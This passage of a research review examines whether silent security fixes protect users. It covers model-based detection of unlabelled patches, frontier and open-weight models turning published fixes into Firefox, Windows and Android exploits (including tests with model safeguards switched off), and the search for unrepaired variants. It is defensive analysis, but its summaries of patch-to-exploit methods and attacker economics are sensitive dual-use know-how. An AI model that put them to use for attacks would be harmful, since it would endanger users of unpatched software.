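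Most detectors learn from fixes with published CVEs, which may not resemble unreported fixes. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Java projects. One detector found 85% of the reported fixes with 99% precision. On 784 fixes missing from the vulnerability databases, it found only 5%, with 40% precision. Training on a much larger collection in many programming languages brought both figures to 44%. Adding a small number of unreported fixes to the training data also helped considerably.

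Even those 784 fixes weren't well hidden, because researchers found them by searching commit messages for security-related terms and then checking the results by hand. That search would have missed any fix with a carefully neutral message, so detectors may do worse on truly silent fixes.

Irsan and colleagues also tried seven general-purpose models without training them for the task, and none did much better than guessing. GPT-4.1 found only 6% of the unreported fixes. These results are limited evidence that silence works, because the researchers asked the models whether they detected a vulnerability, not whether the commit repaired one. A model that correctly judged the repaired code to be safe could have answered no. In the test by Cui and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4.5 caught 92% of the fixes without being shown examples, but more than half of its alarms were false.

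The high recall may also be partly due to memory, because those fixes already had published CVEs and GPT-4.5 could have seen some of them in its training data. Loose and colleagues ran into this problem with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Given only code changes and no web access, it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number or commit identifier. Remembering a fix doesn't show that a model could have identified it from the code alone, so the researchers treated the results of all their large models as upper limits.

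The labels are imperfect as well. Two security experts checked a sample of 200 commits from the same data. Of the commits listed as fixes but lacking a CVE, only 29% repaired something the experts considered reasonably exploitable. A detector that correctly ignores the others is still scored as wrong. The experts disagreed on only 11 commits, which weakens Torvalds's argument that nobody can reliably tell which bugs are security bugs. But they had plenty of time for each commit and spent most of it working out how the surrounding system behaved.

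Li and colleagues came closer to the conditions an attacker would face. They ran their system on 5,140 Linux commits from 2024, all made after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4-turbo. They looked only for fixes to two kinds of memory error, which accounted for 62 of the 69 public Linux and Android exploits they had studied. The system flagged 111 commits, and human analysts confirmed 90 of them. The descriptions of many of those 90 commits did not clearly indicate the flaw.

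That is a precision of 81% in a realistic stream of commits, which is much better than the base-rate example would suggest. The task was easier in some ways, because the commits came from a stable version of Linux, where maintainers accept mostly bug fixes and leave out most new features and cleanup. The system could also read the commit messages. Nobody checked all 5,029 commits the system left unflagged, so the number of security fixes it missed is uncertain.

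### Watching live projects

Security researcher Eugene Lim put the idea into practice in early 2026. *Discovering Negative-Days with LLM Workflows* describes a monitor that passes new commits in open-source projects to a language model, which judges whether each one fixes an exploitable vulnerability. Lim wanted to warn defenders about vulnerabilities that had no CVE yet or would never get one.

Lim illustrates the possible early warning with React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web framework React. A developer committed the fix at 10:00 pm Singapore time on 3 December 2025. The CVE followed at 11:40 pm, and most alert services picked it up around midnight. Lim estimates that the commit could have given about two hours' warning. That may be too high, because Lim calls the copy of the repository that held the fix "now-public", which suggests it may have been private at the time. The public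 request to merge the fix appeared only two minutes before the CVE.

The monitor soon found an unannounced fix in a test release of a tool for the web framework Next.js. The commit's title described a fix for a Windows problem. Further down, the message mentioned in passing that the developer had also changed how the tool ran other programs, which closed a hole that let an attacker inject commands. Lim confirmed by hand that the vulnerability was real, but the model's report quoted a line of vulnerable code that didn't exist. Similar lines elsewhere in the program were exploitable.

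*Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* gives the results after three months of watching ten projects, with interruptions. The monitor raised 152 alarms:

- 47 matched a published CVE.
- 64 had no matching CVE, but a separate AI agent judged them to be real.
- 41 were false.

Precision was therefore between 31% and 73%, depending on how much one trusts the agent. Of the 47 alarms with a CVE, 35 came before the CVE, by two days on average and by almost 27 days in one case. Lim cut the running cost from about $10 a week to about $5.

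This is good evidence that an individual with little money can find security fixes before the CVE system publishes them, but it is weaker evidence about silent fixes. Some of the commit messages openly discussed the vulnerability or gave its CVE number, and Lim found that false alarms arose mainly when the message was unhelpful and the model had to rely on the code alone. Lim also did not report how many fixes the monitor missed.

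### What cheap second checks change

A detector doesn't have to be right every time if its alarms are quick to check. Analysts in Li and colleagues' Linux study needed about 20 minutes for each case. At that speed, one person would take 333 hours to read all 1,000 commits in the invented example, but only 22 hours to check the 67 alarms.

An attacker can stop much sooner, because one usable fix is enough. If a person checks *n* commits in random order and *s* of them are fixes, the average number checked before the first fix turns up, counting the fix itself, is

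(*n* + 1) / (*s* + 1).

For the whole stream, this gives about 48 commits, or 16 hours of work. For the 67 alarms, it gives 3.6 commits, or a little over an hour. The first fix found may be useless for an attack, so a real search would often take longer. A defender who wants every fix has to check all 67 alarms and will still miss the two fixes that the detector did not flag.

A second automatic check can shorten the list. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises from 27% to 62%. The check runs on 67 commits instead of 1,000, so it can use a slower and more expensive model.

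A second check works only if it can catch the first one's mistakes. Lim tried asking a model for a second opinion in a single step, but found that giving the first model more context helped far more. An agent that could investigate on its own did better, but cost more and took longer. Lim had planned to review every alarm personally, but found that unsustainable and came to rely on the agent. The agent's verdicts are uncertain, since 64 of the alarms have no other support.

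A more decisive check is a proof of concept that works only on the old version, which confirms that the commit fixed something, regardless of the commit message. False alarms therefore give less protection the more easily an attacker can build such a proof of concept.

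## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an exploit?

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The time this work takes is *E* in the exposure formula. If *E* is large enough, users are safe even from an attacker who recognises every fix on the day it appears.

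### Five Windows patches in 2008

Researchers automated part of the work long before language models could. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) described a system that started from ordinary Windows updates. It relied on programmers' habit of often fixing a flaw by adding a missing check. The new check reveals where the flaw is and which inputs the old version should have refused. On the photograph site, for example, any request that the added line blocks would have worked before.

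The system compared the old and new binaries to find new checks, calculated an input that would reach a check and fail it, and the researchers then tried that input on the old version. In their notation, *P* is the old program, *P′* is the patched one, and φ is a rule that classifies what a program does as safe or unsafe. They wanted an input *x* such that

φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe.

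Researchers who test AI models today use much the same criterion.

The system succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried. The times below include comparing the binaries and use the fastest method that worked.

| Patched component | What the generated input did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in Microsoft's web server | Read files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Windows graphics code | Crashed the program | 2 minutes |
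| PNG image handling | Crashed the program | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| Windows network code | Froze the computer | 3 minutes 6 seconds |
| Component used by Internet Explorer | Crashed the browser | 6 minutes 18 seconds |

For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

The researchers counted any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit, so a crash was enough. A critic objected in Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working exploits and that the system automated only one of many steps. The objection is fair for the crashes, which would count only as proofs of concept in this report, but less fair for the web server, where the input gave an attacker files that should have been out of reach. They also took control of the three programs that crashed, but they had to launch the attack repeatedly, and the times in the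 table don't include that.

The method was narrower than the title suggests. It needed a patch that added a check, so it did not cover a fix that only made a memory area bigger, and none of its three versions worked on all five programs. The researchers still argued that defenders should plan for it and treat anyone who has received a patch as "armed with an exploit". They suggested obfuscating patches, as JetBrains later did, or sending them out encrypted and publishing the key once most computers had a copy.

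### From descriptions to fixes

In the best-known early test of language models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents 15 public vulnerabilities with their CVE descriptions, but not the fixes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one vulnerability in 15.

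Without the description, the agent had to find the vulnerability unaided. That is much harder than working from a silent fix, which at least shows which lines changed. The result is therefore a weaker argument for saying little about a flaw than it seemed at the time.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox

In a June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues gave six of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The fixes had shipped in Firefox 148 and 149 that February and March. For each fix, the models received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access, and the researchers withheld the advisory, the private bug report and the developers' test for the bug. Attackers often lack such a test. According to *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating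 proofs of concept from patches, 70.2% of CVE patches contain no test files.

The models had three attempts at each flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18. The first took about 12 minutes, and all but one were ready within 40 minutes. The last took about three hours. Opus 4.8, a public model, produced 11, and Opus 4.5, an older one, produced two.

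Mythos Preview was also more dependable. It succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

The gap between models was much wider for exploits than for crashes. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none. Judged by crashes alone, Opus 4.8 would have seemed nearly as capable as Mythos Preview.

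These times make the models look slightly faster than they were. For each flaw, the researchers added the time of the fastest successful proof of concept to that of the fastest successful exploit attempt, and left out the time spent on failures. However, an attacker can run many attempts at once, so failures add more expense than delay.

### The Windows results: 18 crashes, eight exploits

The researchers then tested the models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models received the old and new binaries, a rough reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public advisory, but no source code. Preparing the reconstructions and comparisons took about two hours in total, which the reported times don't include.

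Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 managed 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 managed 13 each. Only Mythos Preview went on to build exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer. It built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

Press reports of 18 Windows exploits are therefore counting crashes. A crash also doesn't contradict Microsoft's ratings, which predict exploitation. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of them. A better counterexample is a single flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely" and that Mythos Preview used to gain full control.

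Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half the flaws in each set, and that the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that one person could turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon". Exploitation was still far faster than the month or more that most of Mandiant's N-days had taken.

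### What the models did not have to do

The researchers told the models which change was a security fix, and for Windows they also supplied an advisory naming the type of flaw. The models didn't have to recognise the fix themselves, so the study measures *E* and provides little evidence about *R*, the recognition time.

The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own. In the real browser, an attacker who takes over the engine still has to get past other defences to control the computer. The Windows exploits required the attacker to already have access to an account on the machine. The researchers did not try to reach a victim in either case.

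The researchers also worked in hindsight, using Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Their estimate that the first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the release of Firefox 148 combines the time measured in the lab with historical dates. Finally, they had turned off the models' safeguards. A member of the public would have faced those safeguards when using Opus 4.8 and couldn't have used Mythos Preview at all.

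Other choices also limited the models: a simple set-up, only three attempts at each exploit, and a fixed limit on how much text they could read and write. A determined attacker could use more resources.

Results on Chrome's JavaScript engine suggest that Firefox wasn't an unusually easy target. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built the *ExploitBench* benchmark (2026) from 41 old flaws in that engine. A model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch. The grader runs each exploit several times, with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that depends on one lucky arrangement fails. Brumley's team, which built the 2008 system, had needed repeated launches to take control of a program.

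*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was able to run its own code in the engine by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this in the standard set-up, though one did it with two flaws when run through its developer's own software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

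Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 898 flaws. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. These figures cover only the last part of the work, because the models start with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The main test also switches off several security defences.

### How much does the commit message help?

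The best evidence on quiet messages comes from *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Riverside. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. For each fix, the model had to crash a version of the kernel from just before the fix.

The model succeeded in 56 cases. On average, an attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4, including the failures. Retrying the failed cases raised the total to 64, and further retries added none. Memorization doesn't seem to explain much of this success, because the model did almost as well on fixes made after its training data ended (52%) as on earlier ones (59%). It did worse on flaws that depend on the exact timing of two events, succeeding with seven out of 24.

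When the researchers then hid the commit messages, the model succeeded with 39 of the 100, about 30% fewer than before. A weaker configuration of a related model went from 47 successes to 36.

This loss is a failure of recognition, because an attacker may know that a commit fixes something without understanding what. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws on which the model failed in every test, and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one of these, the commit message and the changed code both pointed to one kind of object in memory, but the damage happened to another. The developers probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, but a deliberately vague message might have the same effect.

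Still, 39 successes are a lot if the vague message is meant to prevent them. The fixes whose original messages didn't mention any problem are closest to silent fixes. There were only 13 of these, and the model crashed the kernel with six of them, whether or not it could see the message.

Newer models may depend even less on commit messages. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of 18 Firefox fixes at a time when Mozilla was telling its developers to keep their messages vague. The comparison is loose because the software was different and the model had a severity rating.

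### From Linux fixes to Android exploits

Nine months later, two of the same researchers moved from crashes to exploits. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started with 10,301 Linux fixes that had received CVEs between January 2024 and September 2026. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to find out how many of the fixed bugs would let an ordinary Android app take full control of a phone.

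Most of the fixes were useless for this purpose because Android doesn't include all of Linux, and it stops apps from reaching much of what it does include.

| Stage | Fixes remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux fixes with a CVE | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to involve memory corruption or leaked data | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a suitable Android version | 152 |
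| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

The 17 exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's working time and $321 each. Including screening and all failures, the cost rises to $1,692 per exploit. That is close to Anthropic's $2,000 for Windows, although the researchers used a different company's model on a different system.

A separate program tested each exploit by installing its app on a fresh virtual phone with Android's normal defences switched on. To pass, the app had to gain full control of the phone and read a secret file. Over ten trials per exploit, the median success rate was 90%, though two exploits worked only 30% and 10% of the time. The agent also adapted nine exploits to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. It succeeded in 12 of 14 combinations of flaw, phone and Android version, so the results don't depend on using virtual phones.

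The model did more than repeat known attacks. It had no access to the open web, and the researchers found no earlier public exploit for ten of the 17 flaws it exploited. It succeeded more often when a public exploit existed (seven of ten flaws, compared with ten of 28 without one), and it could have seen some of those exploits in training. The most common obstacle was the researchers' $1,250 spending limit, which was reached in 16 of the 21 failures. In two of those 16, the agent already had an exploit that worked during development. An attacker with a larger budget would probably have succeeded in some of these cases.

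Adapting an existing exploit to other kernel versions was cheap. The agent succeeded in all 34 attempts, at a median cost of about $12 for a newer kernel in the same series and $33 for a neighbouring series. An attacker therefore doesn't have to pay the full cost of developing an exploit again for every version of Android.

This study doesn't test silent fixes directly, because every fix had a CVE and the agent could read the commit message. But its costs suggest what a search for unlabelled fixes would involve. Linux received over 200,000 commits in the same 33 months, and Shehada and Qian estimate that having a model judge all the relevant ones would cost $14,960, or about $450 a month. This covers only the first judgement, and more false alarms would follow.

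False alarms are also cheap to discard. The agent gave up on 114 flaws that it couldn't trigger from an app, at an average cost of $3.74 each. At that price, an attacker could test all 49 false alarms from the earlier hypothetical stream of 1,000 commits for about $180. The comparison is imperfect because the 114 were real but unreachable bugs, but the total would have to be far higher to deter anyone prepared to pay $1,700 for an exploit.

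### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview away from the public, and OpenAI can refuse or monitor a customer. Neither control works on an open-weight model, which people can download, run on their own computers and modify. The question is how long open-weight models will take to match the restricted ones.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its general cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had come out only a few months earlier. Opus 4.6 had built a single exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test.

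GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the weights then became public. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerabilities, describes a September comparison by Anthropic on a set of browser-engine flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been available to partners for only four months when GLM-5.3 came out.

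Closed models had also improved by then. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, with six hours for each task, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Lbath and colleagues estimate from 12 security benchmarks that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by about eight months. But for someone turning old fixes into exploits, whether a model can do the job matters more than how far it trails the best one.

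Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which researchers used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These were "one-click" exploits, which require the victim to do something such as open a link. Lbath and colleagues add that the attacks relied only on information public at the time of each release.

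Epoch AI's results are less reassuring than Anthropic's from June because they didn't depend on a restricted model or on a lab switching off its safeguards. Epoch AI also counted results by release, which is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs only one usable fix before the next update.

### Why success with fewer than half the fixes can be enough

The studies agree surprisingly well on how often the strongest model tested could turn a suitable fix into an exploit.

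| Test | Flaws | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Windows kernel (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Chrome engine (Cheng and colleagues) | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| Android, flaws already triggered from an app (Shehada and Qian) | 38 | 17 | 45% |

Some of the agreement is luck, since the researchers chose their flaws in different ways. In the Android study, the share would be only 11% if it were measured against the 152 flaws that the agent tried to trigger. An average time from fix to exploit would also not be meaningful, because in most of these tests the models produced no exploit for more than half of the fixes.

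But an attacker can choose. If a model can exploit a share *p* of suitable fixes, and its successes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one exploit from *n* fixes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p*, the chance of turning any one fix into an exploit, is 40%, an attacker who tries five fixes has a 92% chance of at least one success. If *p* is 11%, it takes about 20 fixes to reach 90%. These figures assume that successes are independent, but a model that fails on one flaw will tend to fail on similar ones, so an attacker might need more fixes. Projects as busy as Firefox and Linux publish new ones regularly.

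Attackers who read fixes can start earlier than anyone who waits for the CVE. *PoCEvolve* examined 26,803 CVEs with patches on GitHub, and in 97.1% of cases a developer had committed the fix before the CVE was published. The median gap was 18 days.

The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study had a similar gap, with a median of 19 days between the public commit and the release. When building an exploit took 30 days, a user who installed the release on day 19 was safe even if the attacker recognised the fix immediately, so the wording of the commit message made no difference. If building one takes half a day, as it did for the eight flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, that user is safe only if the attacker takes more than 18 days to recognise the fix. Nearly all the delay for those flaws now has to come from hiding the fix.

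## Can one fix reveal other bugs that are still open?

An attacker who reads a fix may also learn of a variant, a second flaw that the fix doesn't address. No update for the variant exists yet, so it threatens even people who install every update within the hour. The exposure formula leaves out this risk because it assumes that an update ends the danger.

Suppose the developers of the photograph site add the missing ownership check to the page that displays an album. A "print album" link may still open the same albums without the check. The video page may lack the check too, because the same programmer wrote it. Another company may have copied the code years ago and never heard about the fix. And a developer who rewrites the album page in two years may leave the check out again, which programmers call a regression.

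Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes a fix that blocked only one way to exploit a bug in FreeType, a library that Chrome uses to draw fonts. In 2014 another Project Zero researcher had reported that an image embedded in a font could overflow the program's memory. FreeType's developers added a limit on the image's size, but the program checked the size only after shortening the numbers that held the width and height. In 2020 attackers exploited the same function with images whose real dimensions didn't fit in the shortened numbers. The developers then moved the check earlier.

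The same mistake can turn up in many places in a large program. One Linux function can fail when the computer is short of memory, so any code that calls it has to check whether it succeeded. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 separate fixes for callers that had skipped the check. The examples it lists run from 2016 to 2023, so developers spent seven years repairing one caller at a time.

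Even the largest companies can miss flaws in copied code. Apple and Microsoft each copied Adobe's font software more than 20 years ago. Microsoft received a report of a flaw in its copy in November 2014, and six years later attackers exploited a very similar flaw in Apple's. Stone had little doubt that studying Microsoft's fix would have helped the attackers find it. Fixed flaws can also return through regressions. Stone (2022) recounts that Apple fixed a flaw in Safari in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and that in 2022 attackers were found to be exploiting it.

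### Variants in real attacks before AI

Project Zero tracks zero-days that attackers are known to have used. Many of them resembled flaws already reported or fixed. The table shows counts from Stone for 2020, Stone (2022) for the first half of 2022, and Google (2023) for all of 2022.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Variants | What counted as a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) | Closely related to a publicly disclosed flaw |
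| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) | Variant of a flaw that already had a patch |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) | Variant of a previously reported flaw |

The definitions differ slightly and the last two periods overlap, so the table doesn't show a trend. It also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Still, four of the variants from early 2022 resembled zero-days that attackers had used only the year before.

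The counts don't show how many attackers found a variant by reading a fix. Google's threat analysts attributed four closely related Internet Explorer exploits, discovered between 2018 and 2020, to a single group. The group responded to Microsoft's fixes with slightly changed exploits, and one fix didn't stop the exploit it was meant for. These attackers already knew where the weakness was, so describing the fixes more vaguely wouldn't have hidden it from them.

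A Firefox case is a closer example of a silent fix leading attackers to a variant. Mozilla fixed a memory error in December 2019 but added a comment explaining the change only in early March 2020. In April it rushed out a fix for a very similar error, which it listed as exploited. At most, this order of events suggests that the first fix led attackers to the second flaw. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited the second flaw, because neither Stone nor Mozilla's engineers could trigger it without shutting down the affected process.

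### How often the first fix falls short

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 25,113 CVEs with public open-source patches and found 1,646 with more than one patch. In 830 of these, developers had to repair several branches or projects separately. In 641, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119, a patch introduced a new bug. A CVE could fall into more than one group.

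By this count, fewer than 3% of the CVEs had an incomplete first fix. The true share must be higher, because the count omits incomplete fixes that nobody noticed and variants that received their own CVE. Of the 518 incomplete fixes whose timing the researchers report, about a third took at least a day to complete and 37 took at least a month. In one of the slower cases, Linux developers set an upper limit on a number in a file system but overlooked that the program could read a very large value as negative, and therefore as below the limit. The complete fix followed 18 days later. The flaw was not yet public, but the first patch was, and Qi and colleagues point out that it could have given attackers a clue.

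A well-publicised fix attracts the same kind of study. Researchers who tested the patches for React2Shell, the React flaw from December 2025, soon found two more flaws, one that could bring a service down and another that could expose source code (Security Boulevard, *React Fixes Two New RSC Flaws as Security Teams Deal with React2Shell*, 2025). React (2025) told users to move to versions 19.0.3, 19.1.4 or 19.2.3, but a later revision of its notice listed those versions as vulnerable too. In this case, at least, the researchers reported the extra flaws.

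### What AI has found by reading old changes

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, produced the first well-known result in 2024. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. Project Zero (2024) reports that the agent found an exploitable memory error. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

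This is weaker evidence about security fixes than it may seem. The starting point was a large change to how SQLite handles certain queries, and the team described the bug as only loosely related to it. The team didn't publish a count of failed attempts or false alarms. It also tried to find the bug by fuzzing (feeding a program vast numbers of automatically generated inputs), but failed after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

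By February 2026, a model could find a useful past fix on its own. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, of Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and reading the code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's history, found a security-related commit, and looked for similar code that the commit had left unrepaired. It found some and confirmed the flaw with a file that crashed the program. The team had validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software by then, but it didn't publish how many were found through past fixes.

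Larger studies give a better idea of how common false alarms are. In the 2025 study of Linux, Wu and colleagues drew up 135 rules from earlier fixes, such as the rule that callers must check whether a certain function succeeded. They used Llama 4, an open-weight model, to check 148,664 pieces of kernel code against the rules, and it flagged 22,568. The researchers reviewed a random 400 of these and confirmed 246, or 62%, as violations. On their test set of known bugs, 92% of the flagged cases had been real violations, probably because violations were much more common there than in the kernel as a whole.

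Most of the confirmed violations would be of little use to an attacker. They included 80 leaks of memory or other resources and 85 type errors, and some of the others only made the kernel slower. Twenty-two were more serious because they could make the kernel use an invalid pointer. At the same rate, the full list would contain about 1,200 such violations, though the sample is too small for a precise figure. The researchers did not establish whether an attacker could reach them.

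In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned 2,710 commits that had fixed serious CVEs into 1,033 rules and applied the rules to 14 programs. They tested many of their findings by running the programs.

| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 2,933 |
| Not yet tested | 808 |
| Rejected as harmless or not a bug | 1,099 |
| Plausible, but no evidence from running the program | 382 |
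| Supported by a crash or similar evidence | 644 |
| Confirmed as exploitable (included in the 644) | 62 |

More than half of the findings that the system examined further were false alarms or harmless. FreeBSD, an operating system, accounted for 459 of the 644 supported findings, and four of the 14 programs had none. The 62 exploitable flaws would still be useful to an attacker, and the untested findings could include more.

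The researchers also compared their system with three AI scanners that don't rely on rules from past fixes. They tested each on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and counted how many of 64 flaws disclosed later it found. With a small, cheap model, their system found 33, while the others found 22, 15 and 3. The test covered only one program, and their system flagged more code than the others, which makes a high score easier. All four systems missed the same 21 flaws.

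A system that used rules drawn from old fixes found few of the later flaws in Pillow, an image library. Of 21 flaws disclosed after the scanned version, a typical run found one, and ten runs together found four. In eight cases, the system had no rule for the type of flaw. This kind of search has nothing to match when a bug doesn't repeat an old mistake.

### Copies that nobody repaired

Copied code is easier to search because the searcher only has to check whether the fix is there. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues searched this way without AI in *Did You Forkget It?* (2025). They used public records of which commits introduced and fixed known vulnerabilities to follow those commits through the histories of forks, which are separately developed copies of a project. They found 1.7 million forks whose latest version appeared to lack at least one fix.

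Most of these forks probably have few users, since only 1,364 met the researchers' threshold for popularity. After further filtering, the researchers read the code in 195 cases from 41 forks and confirmed that the fix was missing in 135, or 69%. More than half of the 195 cases came from two forks. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws. Maintainers replied about 13 cases, confirming nine and rejecting four. The maintainers of Sony's Linux fork for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the resources.

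Copies of single files are harder to track, because they don't carry the original project's history. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) summarises two studies. Wyss and colleagues found 6,292 packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that contained another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had known vulnerabilities that npm's security check could not detect. Ramkisoen and colleagues found that fixes took a median of 27 weeks to get from one version of a copied file to another.

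Better-resourced companies are also slow to deliver fixes. In November 2022, Beer (2022) reported that phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo still lacked Mali graphics chip fixes that the chip's supplier had already released.

### Can maintainers find the variants first?

Maintainers know about a flaw while the report is still private, so they can search for variants before attackers can read the fix. The search is also affordable, as one run of the 2026 system on Pillow cost about $161 with a small model.

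In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), models wrote new fixes for old flaws, including one disclosed in 2023 in Apache InLong, a system for moving data. Some of the models' patches also protected a related function that nobody knew was vulnerable, though the researchers hadn't asked them to look for other flaws. The researchers reported this second flaw, which received its own CVE, and InLong's maintainers repaired it in June 2026. Anyone who had studied the original fix could have found it in the three years before that repair.

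Maintainers have to close every variant of a flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a flaw has *v* variants and the maintainers find and repair each with probability *d*, they close them all with probability *d*<sup>*v*</sup>. With five variants and an 80% chance of repairing each, that is 33%. An attacker who searches equally well but independently would have a 58% chance of finding at least one variant that the maintainers missed.

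Real searches aren't independent, which helps maintainers who use the same tools as the attackers. When Wu and colleagues ran an identical search of Pillow ten times, the model gave the same verdict every time on 93% of the code it judged. The findings still varied. Single runs reported between 125 and 147, and only 56 appeared in all ten. A second run added 32 findings on average, so a maintainer who dealt with everything from one run would still miss some of what an attacker's run might flag. Nobody tested how many of those extra findings were real flaws.

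Finding variants also takes less work than fixing them. Wu and colleagues warned in 2025 that reporting thousands of Linux findings could overwhelm its maintainers, and they found some bugs that developers had already discussed but not repaired. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported a similar backlog in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026). After about a month of searching, mostly without old fixes as a starting point, they had found thousands of serious flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Part of the delay was deliberate, because people checked each report before sending it. As of November 2026, Lbath and colleagues consider repair the least measured part of AI's work on vulnerabilities, so it is hard to tell whether maintainers are catching up.

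### What can quiet wording still hide?

In Pu and colleagues' Linux test, the model succeeded about 30% less often when it couldn't see the commit messages, and hiding them would presumably make variants somewhat harder to find too. In the 2025 study of recurring Linux bugs, models also judged code more accurately when they had a one-sentence rule than when they had the original patch. An honest commit message often amounts to such a rule. Developers didn't have to write the rule, though, because a model could produce it from the patch and its message. The researchers did not try this with the messages hidden.

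An attacker who understands a fix that adds a check can search for other code that lacks the same check. The fix doesn't have to be recent. The 2,710 commits behind the 2026 rules all belonged to published CVEs, and they would stay on record even if the next fix were hidden. Big Sleep didn't start from a labelled security fix.

Silence would also have to last much longer to protect a variant. Hiding the original flaw for 20 days may be enough for most users to update, but the variant stays open until somebody finds and repairs it, which took about three years in InLong and six in FreeType. Quiet wording is most useful when maintainers already know about the variants and need a few weeks to repair them. Even then, it works only if attackers neither recognise the first fix nor find the variants another way in the meantime.

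## Are attackers using AI on published fixes?

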